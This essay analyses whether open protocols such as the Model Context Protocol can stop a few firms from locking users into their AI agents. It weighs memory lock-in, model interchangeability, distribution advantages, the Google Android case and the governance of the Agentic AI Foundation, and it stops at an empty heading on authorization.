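# Open Protocols as a Check on AI Agent Monopolies

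## What the Model Context Protocol does and what its advocates claim for it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a published set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside software and data, such as a calendar, a company database or a store of program code. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and anyone may use it for free. *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argued that open protocols like MCP can stop a few large firms from locking users into their AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as sending an email or editing a file, as well as answering questions. The paper argued that this would work only if the big platforms open their data to outside developers and users can carry an AI system's memory of them from one product to another.

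Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss wrote the piece at the AI Disclosures Project, a Social Science Research Council programme that looks for ways to limit AI's commercial harms through better disclosure. The online magazine *AI Frontiers* published it on 30 July 2025. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), a policy brief published that August, makes the same case at greater length and calls for separate permissions to read a user's data and to act on the user's behalf.

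### Platforms, protocols and three kinds of openness

Email and closed messaging apps do roughly the same job, but email runs on a protocol, a shared set of rules that lets software from different makers communicate. Mail servers exchange messages under SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which many firms implement and none controls, so a person with a Gmail address can write to a person on Proton Mail. A closed messaging app is a platform, a service whose owner sets the terms on which others reach its users or data. Its users can write only to each other unless the owner decides otherwise.

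Email is therefore interoperable, meaning that products from different firms can work together while in use. Portability is a user's ability to take data from one service to another, and a service can offer it without being interoperable. The closed app might let people download every message they ever sent but still give them no way to reach their friends from a rival app. Both properties lower the switching cost, which is the time, data or money a user loses by moving to a rival. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users with a product they would otherwise leave. A market is contestable if a newcomer with a better product can realistically win users from the leader, and a market with a very large leader can still be contestable.

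An API (application programming interface) lets other software read a service's data or take actions in the service. Platforms often have one, but their owners set the terms of use. Context is the user and project data that lets an AI application fit its answers and actions to a person or task. Moure and colleagues compare a model without context to a borrowed phone, which has powerful hardware but none of the borrower's own contacts, messages or logins.

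"Open" can describe a protocol, code or a model's weights. An open protocol is a set of rules that anyone may read and implement, though the code and design of the products that follow it can be secret. Open-source code is a program whose licence lets others read, change and reuse it. Open weights are the trained numbers inside a model, which the developer publishes so that others can download and run the model, as the Chinese lab Moonshot did with Kimi K2. MCP is an open protocol, and Anthropic released open-source code along with it, but products that support MCP can still run on closed models, as Claude and ChatGPT both do.

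### Masnick's slogan

The hope that protocols could weaken dominant internet firms is older than AI agents. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, gave it a slogan in 2019 with *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay about online speech published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Critics were attacking Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for removing too much content and for removing too little, and Masnick thought no central moderator could satisfy everyone. He proposed making social networks work more like email. A common protocol would carry the posts, many firms would build competing interfaces and filters on top of it, and users would choose among them.

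This approach relies on competition between interfaces. Every interface reaches the same people and posts, so users can switch easily, and a newcomer can challenge Facebook without rebuilding it. Masnick cited Gmail as evidence. Its users can leave with their contacts and old mail and still write to everyone they knew, which gives Google a reason to treat them well. In a Techdirt post announcing the essay, *Protocols, Not Platforms*, Masnick called the approach the most effective way to "break up" the big platforms. Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine *Reason* that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited the essay when announcing Bluesky, a project to explore rebuilding Twitter as an open protocol.

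Masnick acknowledged that protocols had lost to platforms for practical reasons. Usenet, the discussion network that Reddit in effect replaced, had no obvious way to make money, and changing it required agreement among many different parties, whereas Reddit's engineers could change Reddit whenever they liked. He also placed platforms and protocols at opposite ends of a spectrum, since some platforms run on open protocols and build walls around them.

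The *AI Frontiers* article makes a related case without using the phrase. It is about market power over AI agents, and the protocol it discusses is already in use.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone working in the code editor Cursor asks its AI assistant what issue 1347 in the project Hello-World is about. The project is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and an issue is a numbered bug report or request. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application, in this case Cursor, the host. The host creates one MCP client, a component that makes requests, for each MCP server the user has connected. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's tools and data to clients, and GitHub runs its own. The user signs in or supplies an access token so the server can apply their permissions.

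The client first finds out what the server offers. It may begin with a `server/discover` request, which returns the protocol versions and types of feature that the server supports. Every connection had to open with a fixed handshake until the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers removed it in the version of 28 July 2026, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. The client then sends `tools/list` and gets back a catalogue of tools. Every entry has a name, a schema that formally defines the tool's inputs, and usually a description in ordinary language. One of GitHub's entries is `issue_read`, which GitHub (2025) made by merging four older tools that fetched an issue, its comments, its labels and its sub-issues.

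Cursor gives the model the catalogue and the user's question. The model picks `issue_read` and fills in the inputs: the project's owner and name, the number 1347, and the method `get`. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" for this reason, though it also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The model has no connection to GitHub, so it produces text naming the tool and the inputs. Cursor intercepts that text, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.

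The server now makes an ordinary request to GitHub's API. Issue 1347 is the sample in GitHub's documentation, which gives its state as "open", its title as "Found a bug", and its body as "I'm having a problem with this." The server returns the result to the client, Cursor adds it to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer. If the API request fails, the server reports the failure in a form the model can read, and the model can try again with different inputs.

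This exchange would work the same way in another editor or with another model. GitHub (2026) publishes guides for installing the same server in VS Code, Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Windsurf, Zed and several other applications. Someone who switches from Cursor to Zed can connect Zed to the GitHub server and access the same issues. Moure and colleagues mean this when they write that MCP makes models "more interchangeable".

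### 1,000 connectors or 70

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented the protocol as a way to spare developers from writing a custom connector for every new data source. Connecting each of M applications to each of N services takes M × N connectors, so 20 applications and 50 services need 1,000. Under a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of M + N implementations, or 70. Moure and colleagues call the difference the "MxN integration tax".

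For competition, the total number of connectors matters less than how many the next entrant must build. A twenty-first application would need 50 new connectors without the protocol but only one client with it. Established firms have already built their connectors, so the extra work falls mostly on newcomers, and it grows with the number of services that users expect an agent to reach. The saving depends on wide adoption, because with only one application the protocol would replace 50 connectors with 51 implementations.

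The sum also overstates MCP's benefit somewhat, because some of the work must still be done separately for each pair of application and service. The *AI Frontiers* article concedes this for authentication and authorization, which establish who is asking and what they may do. According to GitHub's instructions, each host application has to configure its own registration with GitHub before its users can sign in through OAuth, the standard login system, and support varies from host to host. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Their July 2026 release moves towards metadata documents that let an application describe itself once for many servers to look up. That should reduce the remaining M × N problem, but each service must still accept the application.

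### The service decides what to expose

Moure and colleagues explain MCP's main limit, which is that it is a wrapper around APIs and reaches only what a service chooses to expose through them. Cursor could read issue 1347 because GitHub's API returns issues and GitHub built a tool for fetching them. If GitHub dropped issues from the API, every MCP client would lose access to them. Outsiders can write servers too (Anthropic supplied ready-made ones for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub at launch), but their servers are limited to what the same API exposes.

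The policy brief identifies a second limit, which is that the makers of AI applications such as ChatGPT and Cursor decide whether anyone else may read the conversation histories and user memories their products build up. MCP allows applications to share this data but doesn't require it. An AI application could act as a server as well as a client and offer its memory as a data source. The protocol covers only the exchange of context, and each application manages the context it receives.

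On this point, MCP is weaker than what Masnick wanted. Under his proposal, posts and social connections would live on the protocol, beyond any one company's control. MCP leaves the data inside services such as GitHub or Slack and standardizes how agents request it. The authors therefore praise the protocol but also propose legal duties to open APIs and memory.

### Protocols as disclosures

O'Reilly instead came to protocols through the idea of disclosure. *Protocols and Power* (2025), the version of the article republished in its authors' newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, opens with Strauss quoting an earlier essay by O'Reilly. O'Reilly claims that every networking protocol is "a system of disclosures", a term people usually associate with warning labels and mandatory reports. In a protocol, each party states in a fixed form what others need to know, and they can then act on it independently.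 MCP's tool catalogue fits this description well, because a developer who has never spoken to anyone at GitHub can read from it what the server does and which inputs it takes.

O'Reilly compares two possible AI markets to a railroad and a road system. A few central AI providers selling metered access through their APIs resemble a railroad, with a hub, spokes and an owner who collects the fares. Open-weight models that communicate through shared standards would look more like a road system, or like the World Wide Web, where people can build and travel without paying a central network for access. MCP supplies the shared standard but leaves the supply of open-weight models to the market. The first applications named on the Model Context Protocol home page are Claude and ChatGPT, whose models are sold by central providers through metered APIs.

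A protocol can enforce format automatically, since a server can reject a malformed request, but it can't enforce conduct this way. The brief therefore overstates its case when it says that protocols can make compliance "automatic" and enforcement "continuous". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists principles on user consent, privacy and safety but states that the protocol cannot enforce them. It also says applications should distrust a server's description of how its tools behave unless they already trust the server. The AI Disclosures Project often compares its work to financial disclosure, but auditors and regulators check company accounts, and MCP has no equivalent check on tool descriptions.

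### How widely developers use MCP

In July 2025 Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 MCP servers and hundreds of applications that could connect to them. A year later the protocol's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare gave statements supporting the July 2026 release, so large cloud companies are building on MCP as well as start-ups.

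Download counts far exceed the number of people using a piece of software, because automated systems download it again each time they rebuild a program. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, lists 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organizations on its project page. That count probably includes contributors to some older code, since the page dates the project's first code contribution to July 2019, five years before MCP existed. Figures from individual services give a better idea of actual use, though there are few of them. At Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries.

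## Why control of user context could create lock-in

Wide use of MCP helps competition only if missing connections are part of what keeps people with the AI application they already have. Moure and colleagues think they are, and their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. AI models are becoming interchangeable, so a firm can't rely on its model alone to keep customers.
2. The advantage therefore moves to whoever holds context.
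3. More use gives an application more context, which improves its results and attracts more users. The accumulated context also raises switching costs.
4. Firms that win this way later extract rents from users and developers.
5. An open protocol lowers switching costs, because it makes context reachable from any application.

Moure and colleagues call the feedback loop in premise 3 the "context flywheel". It combines a personal effect and a pooled one. The personal effect is that a year of conversations helps ChatGPT answer the person who had them, who loses that benefit by leaving. The pooled effect is that a firm can learn from all its users and improve the product even for new ones. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article on US antitrust, Slawson treats the pooled effect as a network effect that can tip a market towards one firm. Only the personal effect is a switching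 cost, so a rival would still lack other users' histories even if each person who switched could bring their own.

### Rents from innovation and extractive rents

In economics, a rent is income beyond what a firm needs to keep supplying its product. Moure and colleagues distinguish extractive rents from "Schumpeterian rents", which a firm earns by innovating and keeps until rivals catch up. Google earned Schumpeterian rents when it was the best at matching searchers with information, and Amazon when it was the best at finding good products at low prices. Extractive rents come later, when growth slows and the firm uses its dominance to take more from the users and developers who depend on it. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this decline "enshittification". In AI, Moure and colleagues expect it to mean higher prices, less privacy, weaker safety guardrails and worse answers.

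Schumpeterian and extractive rents can look identical in a company's accounts. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if customers could leave without difficulty. The Schumpeterian rent would remain, because people would still pay extra for a better product, but the extractive rent would disappear.

Premise 4 rests mostly on the history of Google, Amazon and Facebook, because consumer agents are so new. Colville (2026) notes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that the major AI companies have offered easy-to-use personal agents only since mid-2026. Colville predicts that a dominant agent provider will charge merchants excessive commissions and favour partners and advertisers in its agent's recommendations. The early evidence on advertising is mixed. The trade news site PPC Land reported that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January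 2026, while Perplexity abandoned its own tests for fear of losing users' trust. Perplexity's decision is consistent with its users still being able to leave.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival assistant is worth 60 more to a user than the current one, but switching would mean losing integrations and memory worth 100 in total. The user stays. If MCP let the user keep all the integrations, meaning the connections to email, files and other services, but not the memory, the user would switch only if the memory were worth less than 60.

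| | Mostly integrations | Mostly memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of lost integrations | 60 | 20 |
| Cost of lost memory | 40 | 80 |
| Cost remaining with MCP | 40 | 80 |
| Gain from the rival | 60 | 60 |
| Decision | Switches | Stays |

In general, MCP changes a user's decision about switching to a rival agent when the benefit of switching outweighs the loss of stored memory, but would not outweigh that loss plus the work of reconnecting tools and data. The argument therefore depends on which kind of context keeps users from switching.

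By lowering switching costs, MCP also limits the extractive rents a provider can charge a user who stays. Without MCP, the current provider could raise its price by up to 40 before this user left, because the switching cost exceeds the rival's advantage by that much. With MCP, that limit falls to 20 in the mostly-memory case.

Premise 1 makes it harder for the protocol to prevent lock-in, though. If models are interchangeable, a rival has little to offer apart from a lower price, and the user's gain from switching might be 10 instead of 60. A memory cost of 40 would then keep the user from switching in both columns. Although interchangeable models make it easier for a newcomer to build a decent product, the product is less likely to be so much better that people will abandon their history for it.

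The example overstates MCP's benefit by assuming it removes all integration work, since authorization and the limits of each service's API remain obstacles.

### How interchangeable the models are

In 2025, Moure and colleagues cited Kimi K2 as a free model with competitive capabilities. They also cited OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch models based on price or features, and Cursor and Perplexity, whose users can choose among models from several companies. Premise 1 requires that models be both technically easy to swap and equally good. These examples are good evidence that swapping is easy, but weaker evidence that the models are equally good.

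*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the difference in quality between open-weight and proprietary models as a delay. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The index puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the leading open-weight model and was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

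These delays have not steadily shortened. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delays longer.

How much a three-month delay matters depends on the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. It found that both kinds of model could handle tasks of under eight hours, but that open models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth, whereas in their view nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.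 The delay is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM 5.3, the highest-scoring open model, only matched the scores of closed models from half a year earlier.

For the most difficult jobs, even one proprietary model may not substitute for another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed, and a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took the model 30 hours. A customer with such work can't just switch to the cheapest model. However, these examples are weaker evidence than the measured delays for open-weight models, because they include no comparison with a rival's best model.

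Premise 1 is therefore about right for routine work and much weaker for the hardest work, where open-weight models are still months behind. *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion on AI agents from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, makes the more defensible claim that the underlying model *sometimes* stops being a decisive difference between competitors. Context can still matter under this weaker claim, but a firm that stayed well ahead on difficult tasks could also become dominant by winning and keeping customers through its model alone, and MCP would do nothing to stop it.

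Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, a coding application that offered Claude models, is an awkward case for premise 1. In 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic temporarily cut off the application's direct access to Claude. Moure and colleagues rightly present this as an early sign that model developers may resist interoperability. But if Claude had been interchangeable with other models, Windsurf could have switched to another with little harm, and Anthropic would have had little reason to cut it off. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid supplying a direct competitor, though that motive makes most sense if Claude offered something OpenAI's own models didn't.

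This is only one episode, and Moure and colleagues don't report how many customers Windsurf lost, but it exposes a gap in premise 5. MCP connects an application to tools and data, whereas access to a proprietary model depends on a commercial agreement with its developer. Cursor and OpenRouter can offer a choice of models only while the developers keep selling to them. Open-weight models protect better against this, because a developer can't withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded.

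### Context or distribution

Moure and colleagues' main success story, Cursor, fits premises 2 and 3 less well than they suggest. Under those premises, firms win by accumulating context. Cursor went from nothing to over $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months, which Moure and colleagues call proof that a product designed around context can beat incumbents "sitting on more user data". If so, a large stock of user data didn't protect the incumbents. Cursor needed the customer's own code, which the customer could open in Cursor. The case supports premise 5 (newcomers do well when context is reachable) more than the idea that past use builds an unbeatable lead.

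The rival explanation is that incumbents win because they already control the products through which people encounter an assistant. Slawson warns that the winners in AI may be the companies that dominate the markets on either side of it, such as cloud computing and operating systems, even if others are more innovative. Colville makes a similar argument about personal agents, drawing on *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 Open Markets Institute report on how agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville's article lists the products that five technology companies can connect to their assistants. Google's Gemini has 29, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Search and YouTube, and Microsoft's Copilot has 18, including Windows, Word, Outlook and LinkedIn. Microsoft's list also includes GitHub and the code editor VS Code, so one company can own both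 a service and an application that connects to it.

These counts measure how many places each company could promote its assistant or collect data for it, not how many users it gained as a result. The inventory also distinguishes products that steer users towards the company's own services from products that share data or have proprietary integrations. Some products may do both or neither, so a count of 29 doesn't mean 29 equally strong ties.

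Moure and colleagues name bundling as one of two ways AI companies lock users in, alongside memory, and give Gemini in Google Workspace and Copilot in Microsoft 365 as examples. In their account, bundling matters because it gathers more data in one place and makes switching harder. In Colville's account, it also matters because people see the bundled assistant before any rival. Someone who uses Gemini because it came with the phone may have no history worth keeping and could leave easily, but may never try anything else. MCP can't help much with that, because the user isn't considering a switch.

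In a report for the think tank CERRE, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two dangers. An operating-system owner might shut out rival agents by pre-installing one, or a powerful agent might itself become a gatekeeper and steer demand. The distribution argument mainly concerns the first danger, while the context flywheel helps explain how an agent could become a gatekeeper.

Market shares don't settle whether controlling access to users creates lock-in. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The Autorité considered access to users a severe constraint on growth and cited Copilot in Office 365, Gemini in Android and Meta AI in WhatsApp as advantages that newcomers can't easily match. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top three without controlling the whole chain of products, while Microsoft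 and Meta didn't reach it despite having two of those three integrations. Distribution clearly isn't enough to secure a leading share, and firms that grew while the market was young could do so without it. It may matter more as agents reach people who are less inclined to look for the best one. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics stresses how intense the rivalry is but also says that competition increasingly turns on how companies distribute their assistants. It says new entrants try to spread quickly by embedding their products across several platforms.

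### Whether memory stops people from leaving

The Autorité found that consumers and professionals often use several assistants in parallel (multi-homing), which tends to limit lock-in. Someone who already uses Claude and ChatGPT has learned both, and each holds only part of the person's history. But the Autorité also found that poor portability and interoperability limit multi-homing. Its summary doesn't give the percentage of people who multi-home, and someone who uses two assistants may still rely on one for everything that needs context.

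The Autorité agrees with Moure and colleagues about memory, concluding that an agent's stored history allows more personal service but makes moving to another agent costly and difficult. The 2025 policy brief warned more strongly that users could lose "months or years of accumulated context" by switching. Neither statement includes a measure of how often memory changes someone's decision to leave.

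Some memory should be easy to replace. Moure and colleagues' examples of what ChatGPT stores include "has a child", which a user could tell a new assistant in one sentence. Google's assistant remembers a person's writing style, but a rival could learn much of it from that person's sent mail, if given permission to read it. In such cases, better integrations also make lost memory easier to replace, so the worked example is too pessimistic in treating integrations and memory as separate. *The Future of AI is Personal*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, argues that personalization will depend more on which systems an agent can reach, such as Microsoft's or Google's office software, than on what it knows about someone's private life.

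Some of an assistant's memory has no copy elsewhere. Months of discussion about a research project, including the rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them, may exist only in the assistant's conversation history. Heavy users probably have the most of this memory, and they are also the customers a rival would most like to win. To test whether it locks them in, a study could give a random group of users a working way to transfer their memory and see whether more of them left than other users. This would be better than comparing how often people leave with memory on and with it off, because people who like an assistant are likely to use it more and accumulate more memory, so a low departure rate among them could reflect satisfaction as easily as lock-in.

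## Whether an open protocol keeps a market open

Moure and colleagues concede that one firm can still end up far ahead even if MCP lowers switching costs. Anyone can build a browser on HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, or a mail service on SMTP, yet Google came to lead in both browsers and email. They attribute this to a better product and to how closely Google's applications work together. They also suspect that MCP is helping today's AI leaders, since every tool ChatGPT can reach makes it more useful.

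### Browsers, email and web servers

The concession weakens the argument less than it seems to, because Google was once the newcomer in both markets. Yahoo and Microsoft's Hotmail led in webmail when Google launched Gmail in 2004, and most people used Internet Explorer when Google launched Chrome in 2008. Gmail users could write to Hotmail addresses from the first day, and Chrome could open existing websites. So both markets were contestable at least once. But the precedent does rule out the stronger hope that open protocols will keep a market divided among many firms.

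In 2026, O'Reilly offered a more encouraging precedent. In the mid-1990s, Netscape and Microsoft each wanted to control both the browser and the web server, the program that sends pages to browsers. They raced to build every feature into their own products. Apache, a free open-source server, stayed small and let outsiders add extensions without asking, and within a few years it was by far the most popular server. O'Reilly concludes that a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for another, however each component is licensed. Unix attracted outside contributors despite AT&T's proprietary licence, while OpenOffice was open source but built as one block and never gained much of a community.

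Apache's success is better evidence for modular design than for open protocols. Its rivals used HTTP too, so the protocol can't explain why Apache won. HTTP did make the contest possible, because a website could change its server without asking visitors to change their browsers. But HTTP didn't keep the browser market open. In the same years, Microsoft shipped Internet Explorer with Windows and took most of that market from Netscape.

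The difference probably arose because administrators compared web servers and installed the one they wanted, whereas most people used the browser that came with their computer. Apache's history is therefore a reasonable guide to how developers will choose AI tools, but a poor one for assistants that come with a phone or an office suite.

### Which servers developers favour

Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *MCP in Practice*, looked for concentration among 2,874 MCP servers listed on PulseMCP, an online directory. As a proxy for use, they counted each server's GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks or "likes". A language model sorted the servers into 15 categories, and the researchers checked its categories for the top 50 servers, which held around 70% of the stars.

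| Servers, ranked by stars | Share of all stars |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | 45.7% |
| Next 277 (the rest of the top tenth) | 42.6% |
| Remaining 2,587 | 11.7% |

Web and computer automation, software engineering, and database and search tools together received 72.6% of the stars. In all but two categories, the most popular servers let agents change data as well as read it.

Rosenblat and colleagues worry that the owners of a few services could cut off much of what agents do. Their own list of the top ten servers is fairly reassuring, because a popular server gives its maker little power if users can run their own copy or switch the service behind it. Only GitHub, Context7 and Framelink depend on a single cloud service that a user can't replace with a local copy. The server for Blender, a 3D modelling program, needs no internet connection, and MindsDB reaches several competing databases through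 one interface.

Browser automation was especially popular. Browser Use had 61,000 stars and Playwright MCP had 18,425. Both let an agent click through websites and fill in forms. This takes far more tokens (the fragments of text that models process) than an API request, since the agent may have to read several pages to find one fact. Developers accept the extra token use partly because many services restrict their APIs or have none worth using. Even OpenAI got Google search results through an outside company that scraped them. Browser automation gives agents some access that services never meant to offer them. However, websites block bots, and a redesigned page can break the agent's routine.

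Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that stars don't count downloads and may not even reflect popularity. People also give stars to a whole software project, not to its MCP server. Browser Use and MindsDB are both useful without MCP, so many of the people who starred them may never have used the protocol. That inflates the top of the table. But a company that runs its server remotely and keeps the code private gets no stars, however many people use it. The study also relied on one directory and left out projects containing several servers. Most importantly for the question of AI agent monopolies, it didn't cover clients, the side of the market where such a monopoly would form.

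Later figures show growth but not how use is distributed. In December 2025, the protocol's maintainers reported 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026, monthly downloads had grown about fivefold.

### Android and control without ownership

A company can also dominate an open standard without owning it. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, uses Android as its main example. Android's core code is open source, so anyone may build a phone with it. But Google owned the Play Store and the background services that many Android apps rely on, and manufacturers needed a contract with Google to get them.

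The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over three kinds of contract:

- Distribution agreements required manufacturers to pre-install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements barred manufacturers from selling devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved, if they wanted to pre-install the Play Store and Google Search.
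- Revenue-share agreements gave manufacturers and network operators part of Google's advertising income if they kept rival search services off an agreed range of devices.

The EU's General Court annulled part of the finding on revenue sharing in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed that appeal in *Google Android* on 2 July 2026.

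The judgment weakens the explanation that Google won in browsers because its product was better. The Court of Justice upheld the findings that users tend to stay with pre-installed apps and that Google hadn't shown that quality or preference alone explained this. It also upheld the finding on the anti-fragmentation agreements, which matter a great deal for open standards. People who distrust the owner of open-source software can usually copy the code and develop their own version. Google left manufacturers free to do that but made it commercially unattractive.

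MCP so far has no equivalent of the Play Store. A company can build an MCP client without a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither firm can punish it by withholding something every client needs. The Android pattern would become a danger if one assistant had so many users that services had to accept its maker's terms. Competition authorities might then intervene, but the Android case took eight years from the first decision to the last appeal.

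### Features in one client and loops on one company's servers

Asimov's Addendum describes two ways that AI companies could gain this kind of power. One is to improve their own clients without changing the protocol. A few days before giving MCP away, Anthropic added tool search and support for tool-use examples to its own development kit, which could make its client work better than others. OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for putting other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, was compatible with MCP servers but also required client features that OpenAI documented poorly and hadn't designed for other products. If services had built around those features, their apps would have worked properly only in ChatGPT.

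OpenAI and Anthropic closed that gap. Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that they developed a shared extension, MCP Apps, from the Apps SDK and an independent project called MCP-UI. It launched on 26 January 2026, and ChatGPT, Claude, VS Code and the open-source agent goose all support it. This is good evidence that rivals will share features while each still wants access to the others' developers, but a company with most of the users would have less to gain from sharing.

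AI companies can also favour their own tools by hosting the agent. Developers used to run the agent's loop of tool calls and results on their own machines and could switch to another company's model with few changes. However, they had to resend the full context for every tool call. OpenAI's Responses API, released in March 2025, moved the loop onto OpenAI's servers. Google did the same with its Interactions API, and Anthropic can now also run code and make MCP calls on its servers.

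OpenAI's own web search and file search can run close to the agent loop it hosts, while a request to an outside MCP server must leave OpenAI's servers and come back. Asimov's Addendum predicts that this difference in speed will draw developers towards the provider's tools, but it gives no timings. A short delay would hardly matter to an agent whose model takes several seconds per step, though it could add up over hundreds of quick calls.

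The loss of control over the loop seems more serious. A developer who wants a different model must now also switch to a different company's agent library. Addy Osmani, who co-chairs a conference with O'Reilly, observed that developers rarely alter model weights but constantly rewrite the harness, the code and instructions around the model. Hosted loops put part of the harness out of their reach, which reduces the modularity that O'Reilly credits for Apache's success.

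Asimov's Addendum replies that MCP servers can run anywhere, so developers could avoid most of the delay by hosting theirs in the provider's cloud beside the agent, on infrastructure like what providers already use to run agents' code. But the provider has to allow this, and when the essay appeared, the major providers' hosted agents accepted only remote MCP servers. Developers can also run the agent loop on their own machines, which sometimes works better. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested that Claude Code caught on partly because it runs on the user's computer, with the user's own data and settings.

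### What the Agentic AI Foundation controls

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that hosts many widely used open-source projects. The AAIF launched with eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Each paid $350,000, and the tier then closed to new members. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that platinum members get seats on the governing board and full votes on key decisions, while gold members pay $200,000 each for the chance to nominate someone for a shared seat. The AAIF had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but the largest AI and cloud companies have had much more say than most of them.

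The board has limited power over MCP. It sets budgets, recruits members and approves new projects, but MCP's maintainers control the technical direction. "For MCP little changes", the maintainers wrote when they announced the transfer. MCP's governance rules give the final decision to the Lead Maintainers, and four months after the donation Anthropic employed both of them. David Soria Parra already held the role, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced in April that Den Delimarsky would share it.

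The Model Context Protocol governance proposal tries to prevent capture by giving maintainer roles to individuals rather than to their employers. A maintainer who leaves Anthropic can keep the role, and Anthropic has no seat of its own to fill. Maintainers may still know their own employer's needs best. However, MCP Apps drew on a kit that OpenAI had built, which is some evidence against favouritism.

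O'Reilly seems right to call the move to the AAIF "at least a partial guarantee" of MCP's independence. The move makes it much harder for Anthropic to close or abandon the standard, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to put new features into the protocol, or Google to host outside tools beside its agents. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, has argued that one company's version may become the default on merit, as happened with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The Android contracts show that a company can also make its version the default through its control of other things.

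The foundation has at least brought in one possible rival protocol. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that the AAIF would take over Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. The two protocols mostly do different jobs.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

In June 2026 a group of companies proposed Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a standard for how an agent finds tools before it calls them. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* lists Google, GitHub, Nvidia, Salesforce, Snowflake and Hugging Face among the partners. ARD works much like web search. A company publishes a file on its own web domain describing its tools, and registries collect and index these files. An agent describes its task to a registry in ordinary language and gets back a list of suitable tools, who provides them and how to connect.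 It then calls the tool it chooses through MCP or another protocol the tool uses, so ARD can increase the use of MCP.

Anthropic and OpenAI weren't among the first backers. *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays The Information's explanation that Microsoft, Google and Salesforce want employees to reach every AI tool through their existing products, while Anthropic and OpenAI want Claude and ChatGPT to be the main way to reach those tools. This is the outlet's analysis, not a reason either company gave. Support has since widened, and HKU SPACE's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes how Amazon's agent registry works with the specification.

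ARD's licence lets anyone use it, but the registries could still become gatekeepers. Microsoft acknowledges this risk: "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." It proposes having many registries that can pass queries to one another, so that a company can combine its private tools with public ones. Much will depend on which registry each assistant consults by default. GitHub Copilot searches either GitHub's curated catalogue or the customer's own registry, and Google sells a registry as part of its cloud platform. The web gives some reason for concern, since anyone could publish a page over HTTP but most people found pages through Google. ARD was still a version 0.9 draft when heise online's *Agentic Resource Discovery* covered it, so it is too early to tell whether one registry will lead in the same way.

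### Weak authorization

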